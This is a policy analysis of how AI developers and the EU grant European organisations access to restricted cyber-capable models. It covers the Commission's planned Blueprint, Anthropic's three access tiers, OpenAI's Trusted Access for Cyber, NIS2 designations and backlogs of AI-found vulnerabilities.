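A European hospital that wants to use a restricted American model depends on the company that built it and sometimes on the US government. On 7 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the European Commission announced that it would write guidance on how developers should grant access in Europe. The guidance, titled the European Blueprint for structured access to advanced AI capabilities for cybersecurity purposes, was due in the last quarter of 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published it by 5 December. Anthropic has meanwhile published its own detailed criteria, in which infrastructure status plays only a small part.

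### What the Commission objects to

The Blueprint is one measure in the European Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence (COM(2026) 577). In the plan, the Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons for restricting a model, but objects that they often do not disclose their selection criteria or how organisations can get access, and that many of the decisions are made outside Europe. It fears that authorities and infrastructure operators will therefore get the tools too late to benefit from them.

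The complaint was fair when the Commission made it. In early July, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations on a secret list approved by the US government. A German hospital group could not have used the model, however strong the group's own defences were. Even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had obtained restricted access to Mythos only after what Euronews (2026) called intense lobbying by Brussels.

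### What the Blueprint is supposed to contain

The Commission is writing the Blueprint with ENISA. It gives five examples of the types of organisation that should have their own criteria:

- EU institutions
- member states' authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure
- cybersecurity providers
- research actors

The Blueprint should also explain how to identify organisations of each type. The Commission has not announced whether developers, national authorities or ENISA would identify them.

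Infrastructure operators are only one of the five types on the Commission's proposed list. Including cybersecurity providers would help hospitals that outsource their security. But the 20-person vendor of water-plant software fits none of the five types, because it does not operate infrastructure, sell security services or do research. The volunteers who maintain the cryptography library don't fit either. The list is illustrative, so the final text could add software suppliers.

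The Commission also wants security criteria, so that giving an organisation access does not create undue risk. It has not yet specified them. The "cyber posture" certificates it proposed in January could eventually show whether an organisation meets the criteria, but the law that would create the certificates is unlikely to apply before 2028.

Finally, the Blueprint should include a mechanism that helps eligible organisations get access. This could be anything from a shared application form to an office that confirms an applicant's status. Developers would use it to give early notice of planned access programmes, and organisations with access to the same model would share what they learn.

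Early notice may be the most useful part. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 13 days. An organisation that heard about such a programme on the first day could easily spend the whole head start filling in forms and getting a director's approval. With a month's warning, it could have its staff and paperwork ready.

The action plan also provides for a secure platform where infrastructure operators and public authorities can test AI tools on simulated systems. Participants must bring their own access keys for the models and pay their own costs, so the platform will not solve the access problem. A hospital group that could not get a restricted model would be unable to test it there.

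### Planning for withdrawn access

The Blueprint should include a plan for what the EU would do if a developer or a foreign government restricted or withdrew access to an important model. Such a plan is needed because the American export controls of 12 June cut European users off from two Anthropic models.

So far the Commission has promised only to define the EU's response, and its options are limited. It cannot lift an American export control. It is considering joint procurement, in which member states would buy access together, for cases where Europeans need a model quickly for general use. That could help if a developer charged too much or did not want to negotiate with hundreds of small customers, but not if the developer's government had forbidden the sale.

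Users' own preparation would probably help more. The European Commission's press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urged organisations to start using the AI tools already available, including open-source models. Nobody can remotely switch off an open model that a hospital runs on its own machines. If the hospital group lost access to a restricted model while confirming a flaw, it would need another model that its staff already knew how to use and a copy of its findings stored elsewhere.

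### Guidance that developers may ignore

The Blueprint will not impose any new obligations on developers, so a hospital group that met all its criteria would still have no right to the model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the action plan. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, concluded that the plan has no legal force, though it considered the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure.

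Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirement that developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce systemic risks, including misuse for cyberattacks. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are designed to make a model safer or keep it off the market, so they would be of little use for making a developer give a particular hospital access.

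Developers may still have reasons to follow the Blueprint. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act mentions releasing a model in stages as one way to reduce risk, and the Commission intends the Blueprint to identify measures that fit alongside the code. A developer that followed the Blueprint might more easily persuade regulators that its restricted release was a serious safety measure. It might also prefer one European procedure to separate requests from 27 governments.

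### Whether the Blueprint has appeared, and whether it uses NIS2

The European Commission's own deadline for the Blueprint is 31 December. Its web page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November, still describes the Blueprint as future work. This is weak evidence that the Blueprint remains unpublished, because officials can update a page without rewriting all of it, but no published version has been found elsewhere.

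It is also unclear whether the Blueprint will use existing designations. The action plan cites NIS2 as part of the EU's legal framework for critical sectors. But the passage announcing the Blueprint refers only to "operators of critical infrastructure", and mentions neither NIS2 nor the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. The choice would make a great difference:

- If the phrase meant every NIS2 entity, it would cover roughly 160,000 organisations, including the 60-person food producer.
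- If it meant only essential entities, the food producer would drop out. The hospital group and the 12-person DNS provider would qualify today but could lose their place under the amendments proposed in January.
- If it meant critical entities under the CER Directive, an organisation would qualify only after a member state had identified it.

The CER option would come closest to measuring importance, but it would be hard to use at first. In Germany, for example, critical entities still had no registration deadline in the summer. The Commission could also write a new definition, which would avoid these problems but lose the main advantage of reusing a category, which is that it already exists.

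### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October, three months after the Commission's complaint. Until then it had run two separate schemes, Project Glasswing and an earlier version of the programme that loosened the safeguards on less powerful models. The new programme has three tiers. Approved applicants in every tier can use Mythos, but the tiers differ in what the model will help with.

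**Defense Access** covers everyday protective work, such as responding to intrusions, analysing malware and confirming that suspected flaws are real. Its intended users include infrastructure operators, security teams in other industries, open-source maintainers and independent researchers.

**Red Team Access** is for organisations whose specialists, called red teams, attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Users in this tier can develop exploits. Each organisation can normally give access to at most 75 people.

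**Specialized Access** covers authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and the networks that banks use to transfer money. It is limited to 25 people.

Anthropic forbids all users, even those in the highest tier, from using its models to destroy data on a large scale, knock services offline, cause physical damage or extort money. It also requires users to let it retain their data to check for misuse, unless their organisation has an exemption. A hospital group would have to make sure its staff did not paste patients' records into the model along with the faulty code.

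### How the hospital group would apply

Defense Access would suit the hospital group best. An administrator of its Anthropic account would submit one application for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and business registration number. The administrator would also have to prove their identity and describe the group's security work and how staff would use the model. The group would not have to prove, or even mention, that it was an essential entity.

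The group would have to attest that its staff log in with a second check as well as a password, and that it replaces its API keys (the long passwords that let programs use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, the second check must be one that a fake login page cannot capture, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed.

An attestation is the applicant's own statement. Anthropic can check the group's registration number against company records, but it cannot tell from the form whether every doctor with an administrator's account uses the second check. Germany similarly relies on what organisations report about themselves for its NIS2 register. Anthropic has more control after approval, because its systems can reject a key more than a week old.

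The application would not cover the outside firm that monitors the hospital's network at night. Anthropic requires a security firm to join the programme in its own right, then get separate approval for work on customers' systems. If the firm runs a managed service, its staff must operate the model and review the results, and the hospital receives only the finished report or patch. One approved firm could protect many hospitals that have no access themselves, and Anthropic would still know who was instructing the model.

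### Where infrastructure status counts

Anthropic's criteria give infrastructure status some weight in the middle tier. An organisation with its own red team must prove that it has a proper security programme, for instance with an independent security certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report. Critical infrastructure operators can instead cite a "sector security obligation". A European power company could probably cite its duties under NIS2, although Anthropic does not name the directive.

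This is the scheme's most doubtful use of status. A legal duty does not show that the network is secure or even, as an independent certificate would, that someone has checked it. This matters less because the power company must still show that its testers are competent and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and several other safeguards.

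Infrastructure operators, unlike other companies, also have to supply their "sector registry listing". A Japanese railway could send a link to the government's published list of designated operators, but a German power company could not, because Germany's register is confidential. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently. Without a public link, it asks for the complete, dated document and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough. Critical-infrastructure status could therefore slow the application for operators on confidential registers.

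Eligibility for the highest tier depends on the system being tested, not the applicant's legal status. A specialist firm that tests power grids could qualify even if it owns no part of one, while a power company doing ordinary defensive work would not. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

Applicants also face a review that Anthropic conducts "in collaboration with the US government". The company does not disclose whether officials can veto an applicant. A European bank could therefore have its national regulator's full support and still depend partly on a judgment by American officials, the kind of foreign decision the Commission complained about. Existing Glasswing members do not need new approval for the current models.

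### Published criteria still leave room for discretion

The Commission's complaint about hidden criteria is weaker than it was in July, at least for Anthropic's two lower tiers, because applicants can read which documents they need and how long a decision should take. But Anthropic does not promise to admit everyone who supplies those documents, and some of its reasons for refusal are broad.

Anthropic considers whether an applicant's main business is defensive, whether Anthropic can verify the applicant's identity, and whom the applicant ultimately works for. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could divert the model's abilities or force the applicant to hand over its access. These concerns are sensible, but an applicant cannot tell from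 them which countries or customers would lead to a refusal.

The caution about police and intelligence work could also conflict with the Blueprint. Member states' authorities are one of the Commission's five example types, and some of those most experienced with cyberattacks are police or intelligence agencies. The Commission might consider such an agency an obvious recipient when Anthropic did not.

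An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. That may be enough for a hospital that sent the wrong document, but it would not help one that Anthropic had refused because of the country it was in.

### Helping operators through their suppliers

The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic launched two days after the new tiers, supplies models, engineers and threat research to operators' security suppliers instead of to the operators. The eleven founding partners are four consultancies, five security companies and two makers of industrial equipment, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation.

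A water utility can benefit without having a login or being on an official list, but it must be a customer of one of these firms, which may be difficult for a town waterworks with fifteen staff. Sabin noted that Anthropic had not said whether the partners would get free use of the models or who would pay for the computing. If the partners pass the costs on, the utilities with the least money will be the last to benefit.

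Anthropic is starting with the technology that controls power grids, water systems and transport networks, as well as government systems. So infrastructure determines where the work takes place, but the models go to suppliers. Anthropic describes the founding partners as a small group from which it hopes to learn what works. It has also worked directly with some operators. Johnson reported that the company had offered models and technical support to more than half of US states and to large infrastructure operators.

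### OpenAI's identity-based programme

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 and later expanded to thousands of users. At launch, OpenAI granted access based on identity and trust, not on the importance of an organisation's services. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in a smaller, invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also has an EU Cyber Action Plan to bring its defensive tools to European organisations.

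Under an identity test like OpenAI's, a volunteer who maintains a cryptography library could apply the same way as an employee of a large bank. The test shows who is applying but not whether their computer is secure, so an AI developer still needs monitoring and account controls.

The table compares the role of infrastructure status in these programmes. It also includes Anthropic's June plan for Project Glasswing, because that was the clearest case of infrastructure status giving an organisation priority. Anthropic said in that plan that further expansion would favour essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

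| Programme | Role of infrastructure status | What else counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing (June 2026 plan) | Gives priority, as does maintaining critical open-source software or testing safety | The company's estimate of the harm from an attack |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Describes some of the intended users | Identity, security work, attested login controls |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Not required, but operators must supply a registry listing and can use a legal duty as evidence | Testers' skill, permission for each test, background checks, stricter controls |
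| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Describes the systems under test; operating them is not enough | Authority to test them, need for this tier, review with the US government |
| Anthropic, Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Describes the partners' customers | Partners already protect infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber (as launched in February 2026) | Not required | Identity, or a company's request through OpenAI |

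### What a developer would gain and lose by relying on designations

A developer's access decisions would be easier to defend if it relied on a public designation instead of its own judgement, because applicants could read the rule and challenge how officials had applied it. If several developers accepted the same designation, a hospital group could prove its status once and use that proof with all of them.

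Relying on designations would save less work than it first appears to. For its lowest tier, Anthropic asks who the applicant is, what security work it does and how it protects its accounts, but does not assess how important the applicant is. It would still have to ask an essential entity these questions, so requiring a designation would add a test. The requirement would also exclude the water-software vendor and the cryptography volunteers, who can apply now.

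Designations would be more useful when places are scarce. If a developer had enough engineers to help only 50 European organisations, it would have to rank applicants by importance, and officials who know the local water and power systems are better placed to do that than the developer is.

The main drawback of promising to admit every essential entity is that a developer could no longer refuse one. Such a developer would have had to admit Kaspersky, the Russian security company on Germany's register, despite the German authorities' warning about its antivirus software. Anthropic's own rules let it consider the risk that a government could compel an applicant to share its access. NIS2 was not designed to assess that risk, because a company that provides an essential service in Germany needs regulating regardless of who owns it.

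A developer that relied on designations would also find it harder to match access to each team's work. An electricity company has one legal status, but its red team may need a model that writes exploits while the rest of its security staff only need help sorting alerts. Anthropic lets a company hold different access tiers for different teams. A designation could qualify the company for access, but someone would still have to decide what each team may do.

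AI developers can also change their access rules faster than the EU can. In the first version of its October rules, Anthropic aimed to answer applicants within seven business days and was not yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to build the model into security products. It has since set a two-day target for Defense Access and opened applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. The EU will probably need more than two years to change who counts as essential under NIS2. But a company that can loosen its rules in a few weeks can also tighten them that quickly, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A utility planning next year's security work might well prefer the EU's slower rules because they are less likely to change before the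 work is done.

Under the AI Act, a developer that relied on a designation would still have to manage the risk that people will misuse its model. The action plan does not propose an exception for misuse by a designated organisation. If an intruder used a hospital's login to develop a cyberattack, the hospital's status as an essential entity would be unlikely to excuse the developer.

A developer could get some of the benefits without giving up the power to refuse. It could accept a designation as evidence of importance, still do its own checks on security and purpose, and promise written reasons whenever it turned down a designated organisation. The Blueprint could recommend this without creating a new legal duty. The hospital group would still have no guarantee of access, but it would know whether to fix its login controls, send a better document or look for another supplier.

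## Whether designated organisations are the most useful defenders

A designation can show that an organisation is important, but that organisation may still do little good with a restricted AI model. A useful defender keeps the model secure and gets flaws fixed. Many designated operators cannot repair the software they depend on, and many of the people who can repair it are not designated.

### Criticality and maturity

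In 2025, researchers proposed "differential access", a strategy of arranging access to AI cyber tools so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. They suggested judging each potential user on two scales, criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, either because other computer systems rely on it or because it keeps an essential service running. Maturity is how safely and how well it could use the tool, which depends on its security, staff and procedures.

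The two scales are separate because a waterworks can supply a whole city and still have nobody who understands a vulnerability report. The researchers advised developers to give advanced tools only to organisations that meet four baseline criteria, however critical they are:

- reasonably good security and no history of malicious behaviour
- no major regulatory violations, and a record of following existing security standards
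- working arrangements for overseeing how staff use AI and for responding to threats
- a record of resolving cyber incidents

A designation does not establish any of these, though a regulator's files might help with some of them. A clean regulatory record can also mislead. The 20-person vendor of water-plant software has no NIS2 violations because NIS2 does not apply to it.

The researchers then named three groups to favour. Keystone defenders are critical and mature, such as Apple, Microsoft, the large cloud companies and government cybersecurity agencies. Low-maturity critical actors run services that must not stop but lack the skills or staff to adopt the tools, a common problem in energy and water. Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, are less critical but can quickly use the tools to protect others.

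Under this scheme, keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors get access before force multipliers. Force multipliers would also be among the first to lose access if a model became more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

Some critical organisations with immature cyber security would fail the baseline criteria, so the scheme would prioritise organisations that the developer should not admit. The researchers proposed looking beyond operators to the companies that supply and protect them, including equipment makers, network-monitoring firms and specialist testers. Much industrial control equipment is decades old and cut off from other networks, so adding AI tools could mean rebuilding part of the system. A supplier can instead use the model on its own computers and send the operator the result.

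### Which groups a designation finds

Designations are best at identifying low-maturity critical actors, because legislators set out to cover services whose failure would hurt the public. They are less reliable for keystone defenders. EU law would cover Microsoft because it provides cloud services, regardless of how many computers run Windows, so a company that made an equally popular operating system but sold no cloud services could be left out. Designations cover very few force multipliers, since an independent researcher, for example, does not run a service the public depends on.

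The table rates the five invented organisations on the two scales. The ratings are judgements, and a developer might reasonably change some of them after meeting the staff.

| Organisation | Criticality | Maturity | Closest group | Status under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | High | Low | Low-maturity critical actor | Essential |
| Food producer | Fairly low | Low | None | Important |
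| DNS provider | High | High, if its engineers and controls are good | Keystone defender | Essential |
| Water-software vendor | High, through its customers | Mixed: it can fix its code, but its own security may be weak | Keystone defender, if it passes the baseline | Outside |
| Cryptography library | High, through other software | Mixed: expert volunteers with little time | Keystone defender, if it has enough help | Outside |

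The food producer is designated but belongs to none of the priority groups. The vendor and the library's maintainers are not designated, although a fix from either could protect thousands of other organisations.

### Where repairs stall

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the work that follows, which is to confirm, report and patch them and then install the patches. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company's public dashboard shows what happened next to the flaws that its models found in open-source software. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November:

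| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Not every report went through outside review, as 3,225 went straight to maintainers. Even allowing for these, at least 28,000 candidates had neither been reviewed nor reached a maintainer. Anthropic had also not reported some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

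Sources disagree about how many of the reported flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German website, attributes the gap between this count and a higher one to different definitions of a fix. The lower figure counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of findings, while the higher one includes any patch that maintainers released, even if they never answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repair, but even by that count most reported flaws have no known patch.

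Both critics have a commercial or professional interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick runs a small AI scanning project of its own. The totals also leave out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, and without figures from the partners, outsiders cannot tell how much the project has achieved overall. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

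Some reports also take up more of maintainers' time than they are worth. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a data-transfer program that much other software uses. The maintainers had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine. The outside firms' 94.2% confirmation rate does not contradict this, because it covers only the findings they reviewed. A real bug also counts as valid in that rate even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers do not intend to fix it.

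Giving the model to another hundred organisations that could only search for flaws would add to the backlog of findings waiting to be checked and patched, while organisations that check findings or write patches would reduce it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Through its Lightwell project, the software company Red Hat went further and fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026). In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, partly for patching live flaws, after flaws were being found faster than they were patched (The Next Web, 2026).

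Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects already selects on both scales without considering legal status. According to the *OSS Scanner* page, selection depends on how many users and other projects rely on the software and how exposed it is to remote attack. Anthropic also warns that the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This requirement is a sensible way to manage the queue, but it excludes critical projects whose maintainers are already overwhelmed.

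### Why the software maker can usually do more than the operator

Suppose a manufacturer has sold the same infusion pump to 500 hospitals, and the pump's software has a serious flaw. If 50 of the hospitals used a restricted model to examine the pump, the manufacturer might receive 50 reports of the same flaw, and no hospital would be safer until the manufacturer wrote a patch. If the manufacturer had the model, it could find the flaw itself and send one patch to all 500.

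Duplicate reports are already a problem. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. Findings that wait a long time are more likely to be duplicates, because someone else has had time to find the same flaw.

The early Glasswing results suggest that organisations fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers fix flaws reported to them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the restricted model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By contrast, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May.

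That comparison overstates how much better the companies did, because the Claude Security total is not limited to serious flaws and many of the open-source maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for producing a fix. But Anthropic attributed much of the difference to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

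Even an organisation that owns its code may have too much to repair. In April alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint collaboration software, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. In May, a Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. Few designated operators have an engineering staff comparable to Microsoft's, and most have no right to change their suppliers' code.

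Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Claude Security is meant for scanning "code you own", so it would be far more useful to the water-software vendor than to the hospital group.

### What only the operator can do

A patch protects a machine only once it is running there, and it can stall before then. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that maintainers have added to the main copy of a project's code but not to the released version that people use. Once a fixed version is released, the operator still has to install it.

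Farquhar (2026), who has spent almost 25 years finding and fixing vulnerabilities in corporate networks, writes in *Why Johnny Can't Patch* that large companies struggle to install updates on time, sometimes because the responsible employee does not want to and sometimes because somebody else will not allow it. An AI model cannot give a hospital another night to shut down its scanners for updates. It might help by demonstrating an attack, since a manager who has watched a test machine fail is more likely to approve the shutdown.

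Operators can also correct their own weak settings, which have contributed heavily to past attacks. In 2021, intruders entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote connection that did not require a second login check. Weak settings also played the larger part in the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and the 2020 attacks on Israeli water systems exploited remote controls open to the internet. *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (Hale, 2026), which covers a review by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports that most attacks still use known flaws, exposed devices or poor security habits.

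This makes operators indispensable, but it is a weak argument for giving them a model that writes exploits. A 300-person hospital group can use ordinary tools to find out which of its machines are exposed to the internet, and can turn on two-factor authentication without AI. It would probably gain more from extra staff or a better-equipped security supplier than from the model. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) includes a warning that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

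Some designated organisations are exceptions. A large bank writes much of its own software and can fix it itself. A capable operator could also use the model to work out which of a hundred waiting patches closes a route into its network, or whether disconnecting one machine would block an attack while the supplier prepares a fix. One bank in Project Glasswing used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account.

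The TechInformed article *Anthropic's Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test* says an operator that depends on a supplier should ask who owns the fix, which systems are exposed, what workaround exists and how it can verify that the risk has fallen. A developer could ask applicants for early access the same questions. If a hospital nearly always answers that another company owns the fix, that company is probably a better recipient for the model.

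### Comparing three access rules

A hypothetical example helps show what a developer gains and loses by relying on a list. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for early access and 200 of them would use it well. Of the applicants, 400 are designated, and 120 of those would use it well. The other 80 that would use it well are software makers, researchers and others without a designation.

If the developer admits every organisation on the list and no others, it admits 400, of which 120 (30%) are useful, and misses 80 useful organisations that aren't on it.

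Now suppose that the developer also checks each designated applicant's security and skills, and that the check passes 90% of useful applicants and 20% of the rest. It passes 108 of the 120 useful organisations and 56 of the other 280. The developer therefore admits 164 organisations, 66% of which are useful.

It could instead open the same check to all 1,000 applicants. It would then admit 180 of the 200 useful organisations and 160 of the other 800, so 53% of the 340 admitted would be useful.

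| Rule | Reviews | Admitted | Useful organisations admitted | Share useful | Useful organisations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 0 | 400 | 120 | 30% | 80 |
| List, then check | 400 | 164 | 108 | 66% | 92 |
| Same check, open to everyone | 1,000 | 340 | 180 | 53% | 20 |

The list-only rule does badly unless reviews are impossible. It admits more organisations than the open check, yet fewer useful ones.

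The choice between the other two rules depends on whether it is worse to turn away useful organisations or to admit unsuitable ones. Opening the check brings in 72 more useful organisations, but also 104 more that would waste the tool or fail to protect it, and it requires 600 more reviews. If access means a scanner that returns finished reports, most of the 104 would do little harm, and the developer should probably open the check. If access means a model that will write working attacks, the harm from a single stolen login could outweigh the benefit of many patches, and the developer would have reason to accept the smaller group or make the check stricter.

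The result also depends on how many of the useful applicants are designated. The table below varies only that number.

| Useful applicants who are designated | Admitted by list, then check | Share useful | Useful organisations missed | Useful organisations gained by opening the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 200 | 136 | 53% | 128 | 108 |
| 120 of 200 | 164 | 66% | 92 | 72 |
| 180 of 200 | 206 | 79% | 38 | 18 |

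In the first row, 20% of designated applicants are useful, the same share as among all applicants, so choosing 400 applicants at random would work as well as using the list. In the last row, the list is well worth using, because finding 18 more useful organisations would take 600 more reviews, about 33 for each.

The most realistic row probably depends on the task. If the aim is to install patches and harden networks in hospitals and waterworks, most useful applicants will be operators, and many of them will be designated. If the aim is to find and repair flaws in widely used software, more of the useful applicants will be software makers and maintainers, whom European law mostly leaves out. A developer could test this by recording what each user fixed and comparing designated users with the rest.

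A shortage of reviewers strengthens the case for the list. With time for only 400 reviews, the developer would find 108 useful organisations if it reviewed designated applicants, but only about 72 if it chose applicants at random. It could get this benefit without excluding anyone if it reviewed designated applicants first and the others as time allowed. Anthropic's two-day target for decisions on its lowest access tier suggests that reviewers' time is not the main constraint there.

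The example counts all useful organisations equally, which makes the list look better than it should. One of the 80 organisations it misses might maintain the cryptography library, and a single repair to that library could protect more people than several hospital groups could by improving their own networks. In May, Anthropic described how Mythos had found a flaw in wolfSSL, a real cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library's maintainers patched it, which no hospital or bank could have done for everyone else.

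### Whether supervision is evidence of trustworthiness

Supporters of a list can reply that designated organisations are supervised, and so are safer to trust, because an authority can inspect and fine them. The researchers who proposed differential access gave this argument some weight, noting that organisations in heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare may have stronger compliance systems or face heavier penalties for mishandling AI tools.

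The invented example already allows for an effect of this kind. In it, 30% of designated applicants are useful, compared with 13% of the others and 20% of all applicants. A designated applicant therefore still has a 70% chance of not being useful, which is far too high when the model can write attacks.

NIS2 status is also poor evidence because it does not change when an organisation is found to have weak security. A hospital group that fails a security audit remains an essential entity, since its activity and size are the same. The authority may order improvements or impose a fine, but an AI developer that looked only at the group's status would not learn about the failed audit.

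Regulation can even make an organisation slower to use the tools. American power companies must extensively document their compliance with grid-security standards, and some industrial standards require strict assessments before a company adds AI to its control systems. These rules may well make a company more trustworthy, but if approval takes six months, the company could miss the period when early access gives it an advantage over attackers.

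The results of an organisation's supervision would be much better evidence than the fact that it is supervised. A developer could ask for the findings of a recent inspection, proof that the applicant corrected the faults, and figures for how long it takes to install urgent patches. Suppose that, with this evidence, the check on designated applicants passed only 5% of the unsuitable ones instead of 20%, and still passed 90% of the useful ones. The developer would then admit 122 organisations, 89% of them useful.

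It would still miss the same 92 useful applicants, because 80 of them are not on the list. A software maker or volunteer project without a supervisor needs to show its reliability in other ways. An independent security audit would help, and an open-source project also has a public history of how quickly and well its maintainers fixed earlier flaws.

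## Small firms, open-source projects and independent researchers

Designations miss useful defenders for different reasons. A small firm may do important work but have too few staff to pass a size test, a volunteer project may not be a legal entity, and an independent researcher does not run a service. Each can get some help another way, often through programmes that began in the second half of 2026, but much of that help is finished reports or other people's work rather than use of the model.

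### Small firms outside the law and small operators inside it

The law excludes some small firms because of their size, so a developer that relied on designations would reject them. Others belong to a critical sector, and may even be designated, but lack the people or money to use an AI tool once they have it.

The 60-person food producer is an important entity under NIS2, but only one employee looks after its computers. If it shrank to 45 staff and its finances also fell within the limits for a small company, the directive would no longer cover it. It would then lose any access that depended on that coverage, though its network would be just as hard to defend. A developer can avoid excluding applicants because of their size by accepting those without a designation, as Anthropic does in its Cyber Verification Program, but the food producer would still have only one person to look after its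 computers.

Denying a small firm early access often does little harm to anyone else's security. If intruders stopped the food producer's machines for a week, supermarkets could buy most of what they needed elsewhere. But a flaw in the 20-person vendor's water-plant software exposes utilities in several countries, and the vendor would fail a size test even if NIS2 listed its activity. Size tests suit software companies badly because the number of people who wrote a program is a poor guide to how many depend on it.

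Recent evidence on small operators' capacity comes mainly from American utilities. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that rural water systems usually have no security experts on staff, are severely short of money and run old, insecure equipment. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) describes a free programme for water, electricity and gas utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Its founders say 97% of American utilities fall under that limit, so a scheme that works only for large operators would miss nearly all of them. Attackers had breached more than 100 water utilities before the programme began.

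Utilities may be a poor guide to other small firms. The 12-person DNS provider employs network engineers and could probably start using a restricted model within days. A waterworks has to keep decades-old controllers running, and the person there who receives a report about a flaw in a pump controller might not know whether an attacker could reach it.

Price is another barrier. In August, when Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product, Claude Security, it offered the product only to customers on its Enterprise plan and charged for each scan according to usage. The water-software vendor would be a good customer because it owns the code it would want to scan, but it would have to find the money before knowing how many flaws a scan would turn up or how long they would take to fix.

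### Access through managed security providers

Small operators often hire a managed security provider to monitor their networks. Software on the client's network sends the provider records of logins and connections. The provider's analysts look for signs of an intrusion and, if they find any, phone the client or disconnect the affected machine. If the provider had access to a restricted AI model, its analysts could also check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the client's equipment and write instructions for dealing with it, without the client needing its own access.

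This is also convenient for AI developers. If ten analysts at one provider look after 200 waterworks, the developer can vet one company and ten people instead of 200 organisations, many of which have nobody qualified to apply. Anthropic has also been working with security companies to build Mythos into products whose users cannot direct the model.

Several programmes now give American utilities this kind of help for free. The National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, launched the Water Watch Center in August. It pays security firms to monitor and advise rural utilities, and by November it was working in 26 states. The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, which Greig describes, offers monitoring tools from Dragos, installation by Accenture and training from the SANS Institute. The federal government has its own six-month trial of cyber and AI tools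 in Texas water systems, which it may extend across the country (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*).

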